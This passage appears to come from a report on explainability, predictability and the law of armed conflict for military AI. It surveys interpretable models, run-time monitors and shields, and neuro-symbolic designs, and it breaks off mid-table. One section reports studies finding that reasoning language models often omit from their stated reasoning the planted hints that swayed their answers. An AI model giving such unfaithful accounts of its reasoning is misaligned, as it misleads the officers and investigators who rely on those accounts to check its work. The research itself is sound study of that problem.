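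He would rather rely on close teamwork between a system and its handler, which he compares to that between a combat dog and a soldier. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but its handler can usually predict what it will do, often better than an animal psychologist could. He answers the objection that nobody can foresee every action of an autonomous machine by saying that the same is true of soldiers. Someone who sends a drone to map a network of tunnels cannot know its exact route, because nobody knows what is down there, but they need to be able to predict how it will respond to what it finds.

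One of his examples is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the crew of the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. Wood attributes this to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and doubts that explanations of the system's processes would have helped. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat explainability as a complete solution. But the case also shows that trained people who work with a system every day, the arrangement Wood favours, can still make disastrous mistakes.

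The dog comparison has limits too. Handlers learn how a system behaves from situations they have seen, so when an enemy uses a new tactic, the network can fail in ways its handler does not expect. An army can also install the same update on thousands of drones overnight, and some of what their handlers have learned may then no longer be true. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, test extensively, set their weapons to avoid false positives and do not let models go on learning during missions. If any of these assumptions fails, predictability is much harder to establish.

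He still wants developers to use explanations as much as possible when they design systems and look for the cause of a failure. Kwik and Van Engers want much the same, and they too think commanders need to predict a weapon rather than interpret it. The disagreement is over whether the law requires explanations. On one view, a state that cannot interpret its weapon at any stage may be breaking the law. On the other, explanations are good engineering but lawful use does not always need them. Before an attack, the wording of the Protocol fits the second view better, because it refers to what people can expect. After an attack, the first view is stronger. An investigator cannot learn from a test score of 98% why the other 2% went wrong, and without knowing that, it is hard to meet the duty to prevent a repetition.

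### Tools that only advise

Kwik and Van Engers set decision-support systems aside, and Wood makes no separate argument about them. His claim of "zero value" covers only weapons that operate without human oversight, so it doesn't apply to explanations in a targeting tool whose output a person reads. His warnings about supervised weapons do apply, since a misleading heat map is just as misleading on a planner's screen. But a planner who selects targets days ahead has more time to read an explanation than an operator has during combat.

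The planner has the duties in Article 57 regardless of which software produced the list of targets. Suppose a tool marks a house as a command post. A heat map over a satellite image of the house does not verify this. Photographs of the guards or intercepted radio messages might, because the planner can examine them without trusting the tool. The most useful explanation would therefore show the planner the evidence behind the label, so that the planner could judge whether it supports the label. If a tool supplies only a score, the planner has to verify the target from scratch or skip verification.

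How well commanders must understand such tools remains unsettled. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, finds that a lack of clear guidelines, the use of off-the-shelf products and the nature of the technology itself are undermining commitments to that understanding in Ukraine and Gaza. Israel has disclosed little about how its target-generation and decision-support systems work, so outsiders cannot easily tell what its planners checked before approving a target.

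### What policy adds

Policy documents go further than the Protocol and mention explainability explicitly. According to Wood, the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons includes it among the factors in developing and using such systems responsibly. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles of responsible use, which the alliance kept when it revised the strategy in 2024. One of them covers explainability and traceability and requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable", which leaves considerable room for judgement. Armed forces adopt these policies for themselves. The policies can shape what a state buys and how it trains people, but they do not change what IHL requires of everyone.

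The ICRC puts more weight on predictability. It wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose design or operation prevents the operator from predicting the outcome of using force. The ban would not cover a network whose workings nobody can interpret, as long as its operators could predict its effects well enough.

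The draft that the CCW expert group discussed in the summer of 2026 contains both ideas. Besides the requirements listed earlier, it calls for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for "adequately" predictable and reliable functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but it gives no numbers. The ICRC's summary says the explainability requirement concerns the operation and functioning of the weapon, so a general account of how the weapon works might satisfy it without an explanation of each output.

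The ICRC argues that these requirements, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice. If so, IHL already implies some need for explainability. This is the best legal argument for requiring it, but it is one organisation's reading of a draft. The ICRC also says that existing law "does not provide all the answers" and that new binding rules are urgently needed.

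Two of the rules it proposes would make explanations less important by narrowing what the weapons may attack. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then and a civilian bus again by the afternoon, so a weapon would have to identify its current use. A warship's status rarely changes this way. Earlier versions of the group's text included the second restriction, but the July 2026 draft dropped it.

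In November, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to open formal treaty negotiations failed. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure. Anews reports that the experts may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto, had backed a call for negotiations. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, tools that only advise would probably fall outside the instrument even if it becomes binding.

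## How much performance transparency costs

If interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones, armed forces would have little reason to accept opacity. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) assumed, as many engineers do, that making a system interpretable means giving up some performance. The evidence for this is fairly weak for tabular data and much stronger for images or raw signals.

### The DARPA chart

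A well-known chart plots the performance of machine-learning methods against how explainable they are. Neural networks perform best but are the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions, perform worst but are the easiest to explain. The chart comes from a DARPA programme that funded research teams to make AI systems easier to explain. The programme's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It noted that early rule-based systems could print out the steps of their reasoning, but that learned models worked better.

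This history compares handwritten rules with models learned from data, but people can read some learned models too. An algorithm can build a readable decision tree from the same 50,000 radar tracks that train a neural network, so the fair comparison is between the tree and the network.

The chart does not make that comparison. Gunning, who managed the programme, and Aha call it a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that it shows no data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018 would be a fair test of readable models.

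Rudin considers it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of them from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, an advantage that comparing algorithms on fixed data doesn't measure.

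### Why a simple model may fit as well

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. A limited amount of data is rarely enough to identify a single best model. Suppose the best model for the radar post mislabels 2.6% of tracks and the engineers would accept up to 3%. A huge number of different formulas may meet that limit. Rudin calls these formulas the Rashomon set, and a larger set is more likely to include a formula that people can read. She suspects that such sets are often large, because very different algorithms are often about equally accurate on the same data.

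Someone still has to find the simple model. One method searches for the list of rules that minimises this sum:

share of training examples labelled wrongly + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Say a list of three rules mislabels 5% of tracks and a list of ten mislabels 3%. Error plus penalties comes to 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 for the short list and 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 for the long one, so the search selects the short list. If λ is 0.001, the totals are 0.053 and 0.040, and it selects the long one.

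Such searches can be very hard to compute, but Rudin reports that an algorithm called CORELS found the best list for a set of Florida criminal records in under a minute. The list has three rules, which use age, sex and the number of earlier offences to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

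The argument gives reason to expect readable models in many fields, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular task. Models that are equally accurate on test data can also behave differently elsewhere. Two models could each label 97% of the radar tracks correctly and still classify the crippled airliner differently. This is a good reason to prefer the readable one, since engineers can check in advance how it treats silence. It also means that equal accuracy on test data is weak evidence of equal accuracy on a changed battlefield.

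### Comparisons on tables of data

In tabular data, each row is one observation, such as an aircraft, and each column is one variable, such as its speed. A generalised additive model is a readable model for such data that scores each variable separately and adds up the scores. With made-up numbers, a silent transponder might add 2.0, a position 40 km off the air route 1.5, and a speed of 600 km/h −1.0, so anyone can see that the silent transponder contributed most. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts the total of 2.5 into a probability of 0.92 that the aircraft is military.

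These models can miss effects that variables have only in combination. Silence, for example, is much weaker evidence when someone is jamming transponders. The engineers can add a score for that pair of conditions, say −1.8, which lowers the total to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67. But if the right answer depends on combinations of many variables, there will be too many extra scores to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but worse where such combinations dominate.

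*It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 study by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, compared the performance of opaque and readable models on two public datasets. The first task was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese school records belonged to pupils who would fail, and the second was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. For each task, the researchers trained three types of opaque model and four types of readable model. They measured overall accuracy and precision in the top quarter, which is the share of correct picks among the 25% of cases that the model ranked highest.

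| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Pupils | Precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The best models differed in accuracy by less than 0.01 before rounding. But on the top quarter of the houses, the opaque model was ahead by seven percentage points. If tax assessors visited a quarter of the houses, about 5,400, they would make roughly 380 more useful visits with the opaque model. A targeting staff that can examine only the top of a long list is in a similar position, so it should compare models on that part of the list. All the opaque models in this study combined many decision trees, and none was a neural network. The absence of neural networks matters little for tabular data, where combinations of trees generally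 outperform deep networks, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*.

Larger comparisons also find that the loss in performance is often small. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication, describes a test on nearly 100 standard datasets, in fields such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. For almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace the opaque one without loss of accuracy. For the other 30% or so, the more explainable model was less accurate, and a buyer cannot tell which group a new task belongs to without trying both kinds of model.

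Transparent models sometimes take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Methods that explicitly search for very compact models took significantly longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax". An armed force that trains a model once can easily accept the extra time, but one that has to retrain every few days because the enemy keeps changing tactics may not be able to.

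None of these datasets includes an enemy, who could exploit a transparent model. An enemy who learns that a civil transponder code lowers the estimated probability that an aircraft is hostile can send one from a bomber. Defenders of opaque models sometimes argue that secrecy keeps people from gaming a system. Rudin replies that gaming does little harm to a well-designed system, since someone who works to raise their credit score should become more creditworthy in the process. This reasoning does not carry over to war, because the bomber is just as hostile after sending the code.

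### Images and signals

Making an image model small does not make it readable. People can follow a rule about three columns of a table, but a rule about pixel brightness is unreadable even if it uses only a few of an image's 307,200 values. Deep networks also have their clearest lead in fields with plentiful data. The DARPA chart is closer to the truth for images and for these fields.

Rudin argues that image models can still be partly readable, and describes a network that classifies birds by comparison. During training, the network selects parts of the training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It then compares parts of a new picture with the prototypes, scores each resemblance and adds up the scores for every species. The species with the highest total becomes the label. The user sees the prototypes and the scores that the network used to choose the label.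 Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train.

A military version could match part of a vehicle to a stored picture of a tank's turret, and an analyst could judge whether the two look alike. But the network's opaque layers would still produce the similarity score. If a water tank on a lorry gets a high score as a turret, the analyst can see the mistake but not why the network made it. Seeing the match is still far more useful than seeing only a score of 0.97. Tests on bird photographs cannot show whether these networks would remain as accurate with camouflage, smoke and poor cameras.

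Opaque models' lead on images can also be partly illusory. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the patient's health. A model like this can do well in tests at the hospitals that supplied the data and then fail at one with different equipment. Similarly, a network that has learned to recognise the desert behind enemy tanks could do well in tests and then fail in other terrain.

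### Explanations made afterwards

An armed force could try to avoid losing performance by keeping an accurate but opaque model and adding a tool that explains its outputs. SHAP and LIME, two popular examples, estimate how much each input contributed to an output. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) warns that their results may not accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

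Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything a model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that people can read must leave things out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one output in ten, and the user does not know which ones.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while giving the wrong reasons for them. Suppose engineers find that the rule "silent transponder means military" reproduces 90% of the labels from the radar post's network. The network might instead rely on how aircraft climb and turn, and the rule would still work because nearly all the silent aircraft in the training data were bombers and flew like bombers. In that case, if an airliner's transponder fell silent, the network would still label it civilian, but a commander who trusted the rule would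 expect the label "military". Rudin makes the same point about a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation could name race and match most predictions, although the model never uses it.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that summarise a whole model. Engineers can check a narrower claim directly. If they claim that *p* would have been 0.20 had the airliner's transponder replied, they can change that one input and rerun the network. If the result is 0.20, the claim is true, even though it describes very little of the network. Rudin objects that such statements do not help people take account of facts outside the data. An officer who hears by telephone that an airliner has lost electrical power still does not know how far that should lower the 0.97.

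### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which resembles the account a court would ask of an officer. Reasoning models produce a long working text before giving the user a shorter answer. Researchers can test how faithful these texts are by planting a misleading hint in the question. If the model gives the wrong answer the hint suggested, a faithful text should mention the hint.

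In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers when they give an account of their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends this work to several families of models. One automated judge classified 69.7% of the accounts as faithful, and another classified 82.6% as faithful. The 13-point gap shows that these measurements are rough, but by either count a substantial share of accounts, between about a sixth and a third, omitted what drove the answer. Accounts were less often faithful when the hint applied social pressure, for example by appealing to the user's opinion, than when it involved breaking a rule.

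The answer that users read may be less faithful than the model's working text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The working text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases. The rate ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's. According to *Lie to Me*, the working text typically acknowledges the hint and the visible answer leaves it out.

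These were exam questions, and some of the wrong answers might have matched the hint by chance. But omissions were probably easier to detect in the experiments than they would be in practice, because the researchers knew what they had planted. An officer might ask a language model to assess a house and call it "the command post" in the request. The model replies with a paragraph about guards and aerials. If the officer's wording swayed the answer, the paragraph may not mention that, and the officer will mistake the answer for independent confirmation. The officer still has to check the model's claims against other evidence. Keeping the working text as well as the answer would give investigators more evidence to examine.

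### When reviewers change the result

The comparisons so far count the errors a model makes, but if people review its outputs before anyone acts on them, the errors that remain after review matter more. Suppose an opaque model gets 40 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The reviewers see only scores and catch 5 of the errors, which leaves 35. A readable model gets 60 of the same decisions wrong, but the reviewers can see its reasons and catch 35 of the errors. That leaves 25, which is fewer than with the opaque model even though the readable model made more errors.

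The number of errors left after review is *e* × (1 − *c*), where *e* is the number of errors the model makes and *c* is the share that reviewers catch. Here *c* is 12.5% for the opaque model and about 58% for the readable one. For the readable model to match the opaque one, reviewers would have to catch 25 of its 60 errors, or about 42%. If they caught only 12.5%, about 52 errors would remain and the readable model would be clearly worse.

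So the choice depends on whether reviewers catch more errors with the readable model, which can't be assumed. Bell and colleagues found that people understood the readable models no better than the opaque ones, although the study tested whether people could predict outputs and name important inputs, not whether they could catch errors. Reviewers may also catch errors without any help from the model. If checking flight schedules revealed 20 of the opaque model's 40 errors, 20 would remain, and the opaque model would be the better choice unless the same checks also improved the readable model's results.

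Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 100 correct decisions from the readable model, that might be acceptable for a list of targets that can wait, but disastrous for a ship under attack. When a drone has lost its link, nobody can review its decisions, so the comparison is again 40 against 60.

### Minimum values for both

In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), Kwik and van Engers return to the question they had left open. They argue that IHL requires minimum values for both performance and explainability, and that performance should take priority once a system reaches both. This means discarding every model that falls below either minimum, then choosing the best performer among the rest. Higher accuracy therefore cannot make up for too little explainability, and explainability above the minimum does not affect the choice.

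The guideline draws on principles such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians, according to a summary by the Asser Institute (2024), a centre for international law in The Hague. Both principles are relevant to performance, because an unreliable weapon endangers civilians. Explainability matters for assigning blame, as Kwik and Van Engers argued in 2021.

The guideline is qualitative, so a state has to set the minimums itself. It also has to know how well the alternatives perform. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of readable ones. Applied to weapons, this rule would at least force developers to try a readable model before claiming that none is good enough.

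Suppose a gun defending a warship on the open sea could use either an opaque network that fails to stop 1 incoming missile in 100 or a readable model that fails to stop 3 (the numbers are made up). The crew has seconds to react, so reviewers would catch almost none of its errors. With few civilians nearby, the network may be explainable enough if the crew knows when the gun works, engineers can rank the inputs by importance and the ship keeps a record. If the network meets that standard and rarely fires at anything harmless, the guideline favours it. In a strait with airliners overhead, like the one where the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the most important error would be firing at a civilian aircraft, and a network that did well on the open sea might fail the performance minimum.

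Suppose a tool proposes buildings to attack in a city, and planners have hours to check each one. As in the earlier example, the opaque model makes 40 errors and the more transparent one makes 60. If the opaque model supplies only a score, planners cannot use its output to verify a target. There is then a strong case that it falls below the explainability minimum, which would make its greater accuracy irrelevant. If its developers add a display of the photographs and intercepts behind each proposal, it may meet the minimum, and the choice between the models would then depend on performance.

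Which model performs better depends on whether errors are counted before or after human review. Before review, the opaque model performs better, with 40 errors to the readable model's 60. After review, 35 of the opaque model's errors remain and 25 of the readable model's, so the readable model performs better, provided the new display does not help reviewers catch many more of the opaque model's errors. The count after review is better for this purpose because IHL protects civilians from attacks, and an error that a planner catches does not lead to an attack.

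If the tool has to work from drone images, the state may find that no model is both accurate and readable enough to meet the guideline. It can then leave the job to people, or divide it so that a network identifies the objects in the images and a readable model is used to assess what they mean.

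## Ways of joining rules and learned components

A decision can be divided between a network that identifies objects and a readable model that assesses them. Rules can also check a network's proposals, influence its training, replace it after training, or direct several networks. Each arrangement gives a different guarantee and leaves a different part of the decision unexplained.

Researchers often call these combinations neuro-symbolic AI. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, describe them with a general formula that simplifies to *y* = *g*(*f*(*x*), *z*), where the network *f* processes the input *x*, *z* is the rule or other written knowledge, and *g* combines the network's result with *z* to produce the output *y*. They note that *g* can vary widely, so the formula fits almost any hybrid. They suggest that the approach could revolutionise military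 operations, but how transparent or safe a particular system is depends on its designers' choice of *g*.

Some of the earlier work in the survey aimed to help commanders plan. Deep Green, a concept from 2008, would have used live information and simulations to generate plans that commanders could adapt as events unfolded. DARPA has since funded research on hybrids specifically, under the name Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning.

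### Perception feeds the rules

The hybrid at the radar post and the targeting framework that Kwik and colleagues propose both belong to this type. A network turns sensor data into labels or probabilities, and rules turn those into a decision such as "attack" or "hold fire".

The rules can treat a network's output as a fact once it passes a threshold, but this discards the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a rule allows the radar post to fire only if the aircraft is military and the sea below is clear of ships. One network gives the first condition a probability of 0.96 and another gives the second the same, so both pass a threshold of 0.95. But if the conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, which is below the threshold.

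Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, present a programming language that carries such probabilities through the rules. It extends ProbLog, a logic language in which a fact can have a probability, by letting a neural network supply the probability. One of their examples is a game with two coins and an urn. The player wins by drawing a red ball or by getting heads on at least one coin. A network looks at pictures of the coins and gives the first a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2. The program puts the chance of a red ball at 0.5. To work out the chance of winning, the software goes through four steps:

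1. It collects the rules and facts that bear on the question and runs the network on each picture they mention.
2. It rewrites them as one logical formula, which here is "red, or heads on coin 1, or heads on coin 2".
3. It compiles the formula into a diagram of ANDs and ORs, arranged so that it counts no case twice.
4. It enters the probabilities at the bottom of the diagram and works upwards, multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR.

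The player loses only if both coins show tails and the ball is not red, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. The chance of winning is therefore 0.96. The software can also calculate how much each input affects the result. Raising the first coin's probability of heads by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by 0.004, but the same change to the second coin raises it by only 0.0005.

The calculation that produced the answer also gives an investigator a faithful explanation of how the network's outputs led to it. But the explanation starts from the 0.9 without explaining it. Similarly, the answer is guaranteed to follow from the rules and the probabilities, but the probabilities are not guaranteed to be right. ProbLog also treats its basic facts as independent, so if jamming can mislead both networks at the radar post at once, the 0.92 is wrong too.

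The design is adaptable because the network can recognise pictures nobody listed in advance, and engineers can often change the rules without retraining the network. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, labelling each pair only with its sum. The program contained the rule for addition, so the network had to learn only what the digits look like. It learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network trained to read the sum directly. After a small change to the rules, the program could also add three-digit numbers, although somewhat less accurately because mistakes on single digits add up.

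Training on final results alone can make a system less transparent. Suppose a player wins a game if two coins match. If the network labels every head "tails" and every tail "heads", the system will still predict every result correctly. The log would record two tails when the coins showed two heads, and no test of the results would reveal the mistake. A military system that learned only from whether its final decisions were right could have similar undetected errors in its intermediate variables. Testers should therefore check the network's labels directly, even if the final decisions look good.

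### Rules check proposed actions

A rule-based component, which engineers call a run-time monitor, can also check each action before the machine carries it out. The monitor receives the proposed action and the facts needed to assess it. If the action breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it or replaces it with a safer one; otherwise it lets the action through unchanged.

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the ethical governor, a monitor that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the software proposes an attack, the governor permits it only if the robot's orders require the attack and no prohibition from IHL or the rules of engagement applies. It then searches for a weapon and a way of using it that would reduce harm to civilians. The governor does not depend on how the control software arrived at the proposal,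 so that software could be a neural network. But if the sensors fail to identify a hospital, the governor will not apply the rule that protects it.

A monitor that checks only the next moment often acts too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor called a shield that plans ahead. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but if 2 litres a second come in and nothing flows out, the tank will hold 101 litres three seconds later. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank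 holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen.

Software computes these limits from the written rules and a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. It treats the problem as a game between the machine and its environment. It lists the possible situations, 602 for the tank, and marks those that break a rule as lost. It then also marks as lost any situation where, whatever the machine does, the environment's response could lead to a lost one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. At run time the shield allows only actions that keep the machine out of lost situations, however the environment responds.

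Engineers can place the shield before the learned component, so that the component chooses from a list of safe actions, or after it, so that the shield replaces unsafe choices. The second arrangement works even with a network that is already trained, without retraining it. In both arrangements, the learned component can still adapt, because the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

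Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded machine can break a rule only after the environment has done something the model excludes. If rain raised the inflow to the tank to 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. Worse, nothing then requires the shield to block any action, because the machine only has to behave correctly in environments that fit the model, and their construction counts every situation in which the model has proved wrong as won. A weapon's designers would want an observation that contradicts the model to stop the attack, or at least to alert a person.

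In a driving simulation, a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The researchers also shielded an agent that played the submarine game *Seaquest*. The shield's rules required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it from surfacing without divers aboard while it had plenty of oxygen. The shielded agent scored about as well as the unshielded one and broke neither rule. But the agent saw only the screen, while the shield got its information directly from the simulator, so the shield avoided the perception errors that a monitor on a real drone would have to deal with.

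Shields have since become easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. The model can include an adversary that tries to catch the agent, and the shield then assumes the adversary will make the move that is worst for the agent. This assumption suits war better than a model of average behaviour. Users do not have to read the generated model, which is convenient in a simulator whose code defines everything that can happen. No such code exists for a battlefield, so people would have to examine a military model closely.

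The best-known military use of a run-time monitor with learned components is on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew the intercepts Lockheed Martin reported. According to The Air Current, its system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft operating safely. The system was first shown to work in the late 1990s. Engineers left it unchanged when they prepared the aircraft for machine-learning models in 2022, and it could limit what the models did without needing information about how they worked.

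The teams went from installing learned agents to fighting crewed F-16s in less than a year, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Over 21 test flights, they made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. They tried defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones, and in the dogfights the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The defence publication ADBR reports that a safety pilot was aboard and could take control, and quotes a participant who described some differences from the simulations but no major issues. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes the same safety-pilot arrangement for the aircraft's planned tests of missile-evasion agents.

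Flights that pair a learned pilot with an older monitor are good evidence that engineers can combine the two, but weaker evidence about monitors that check compliance with the laws of war. An aircraft's instruments can measure its speed and altitude well, but whether a vehicle is an ambulance is a judgement about the outside world. If the monitor relies on the same network as the agent to recognise the ambulance, it will repeat the network's mistake. Independent software helps only if the facts also come from an independent source. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests on uncrewed aircraft in which the safety functions run independently of the autopilot and assess risk during the flight. These functions can carry out a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot.

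A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. Holding fire usually works if the rules only protect civilians. If another rule requires the machine to defend a ship, every available action may break one of the two rules in some situations, and software cannot then compute a shield that satisfies both. People have to decide in advance which rule takes priority in such cases.

A monitor's log can show which rule blocked an action and what the action might have led to, but for an allowed action it shows only that no rule prohibited it. Neither record explains why the network proposed the action.

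### Rules shape the training

Instead of checking a network afterwards, engineers can train it to follow the rules in the first place. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a second term that measures how far the outputs are from satisfying a rule:

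semantic loss = −ln(probability that the outputs satisfy the rule)

Suppose a network gives a vehicle a probability of 0.8 of being a tank and 0.1 of being an ambulance, and the rule requires exactly one of the two labels. It can be satisfied in two ways:

- tank but not ambulance: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- ambulance but not tank: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

These add up to 0.74, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. If training moves the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.02, the rule's probability rises to 0.932 and the semantic loss falls to 0.07. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus the semantic loss multiplied by a weight, which sets how much the rule counts.

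The rule does not indicate which label is right. A network that gave the tank 0.1 and the ambulance 0.8 would have the same semantic loss of 0.30, and training could make it more confident in the wrong label. Only the ordinary loss, which depends on labelled examples, steers the network towards the correct label.

The finished network has the same inputs and outputs as one trained without the rule, and nothing enforces the rule when the network runs. Xu and colleagues tested how often networks' outputs satisfied the rules in two tasks. In one, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some links missing. In the other, it had to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others.

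| Task | Measure | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | Valid path | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Paths | Correct path | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Rankings | Valid ranking | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Rankings | Correct ranking | 1.0% | 13.6% |

The improvement is large, but about 30% of the outputs on the grid were still not valid paths. The researchers deliberately chose difficult rules and simple networks, so a better network might comply more often. Even so, a network that obeys a ban on attacking hospitals 99% of the time does not meet the ban. Engineers can add a monitor that rejects any output that breaks the rule. The two designs work well together because the training leaves the monitor with much less to block. On the grid, the monitor would reject 93% of the ordinary network's outputs but only about 30% of those from the network trained with the semantic loss.

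The method also helps when labelled examples are scarce, as they often are for enemy equipment. With only 100 labelled pictures of clothing, the rule that each picture has exactly one label raised accuracy from 69% to 87%, because the network could also learn from unlabelled pictures. When every picture was labelled, the rule made almost no difference.

Two rules with the same logical meaning always produce the same semantic loss, so an engineer can reword a rule without affecting the training. Some competing methods lack this property. However, *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that semantic loss works only with propositional logic, whose statements are about particular items. An engineer can write a rule for three named vehicles, but not a general rule for every vehicle near a hospital. DeepProbLog uses first-order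 logic, which can express general rules.

This design adds the least transparency. An investigator can test whether an output obeys the rule, but cannot tell from the weights where the rule is or how strongly it affected the output. If the rules of engagement change, the engineers have to retrain the network.

### A readable copy replaces the network

Engineers can also train an opaque network first and then build a readable model that imitates it. This is called policy distillation. A policy is whatever determines an agent's action in each situation, and the readable version is usually a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduce an algorithm for it called VIPER:

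1. Run the trained network in a simulator and record each situation together with the action it chooses.
2. Train a decision tree on these records.
3. Let the tree control the agent, and use the network to label the situations this leads to with the action it would have chosen.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, draw a sample in which the most consequential situations appear most often, and train a new tree on it.
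5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because a tree that makes small mistakes reaches situations that the network never reached. For step 4, the algorithm gives each situation a weight equal to the reward the network can expect there minus the reward it could expect after the worst available action. In the video game Pong, the weight is small while the ball is far away, because most moves hardly matter then, and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

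The weights are there because agreement with the network can be a poor guide to performance. Bastani and colleagues describe an agent that must walk left along a corridor and turn at one spot to collect a reward. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network at every step except the turn and earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees at almost every step but finds another reward nearly as large. A developer who claims that a tree reproduces 98% of a network's choices should therefore also report what happens in the other 2%.

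In their experiments, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score at Pong. A method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

Smaller trees can lose much more. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limits the size of its trees to 1,024 and compares them with the original networks on ten tasks, including these:

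| Simulated task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
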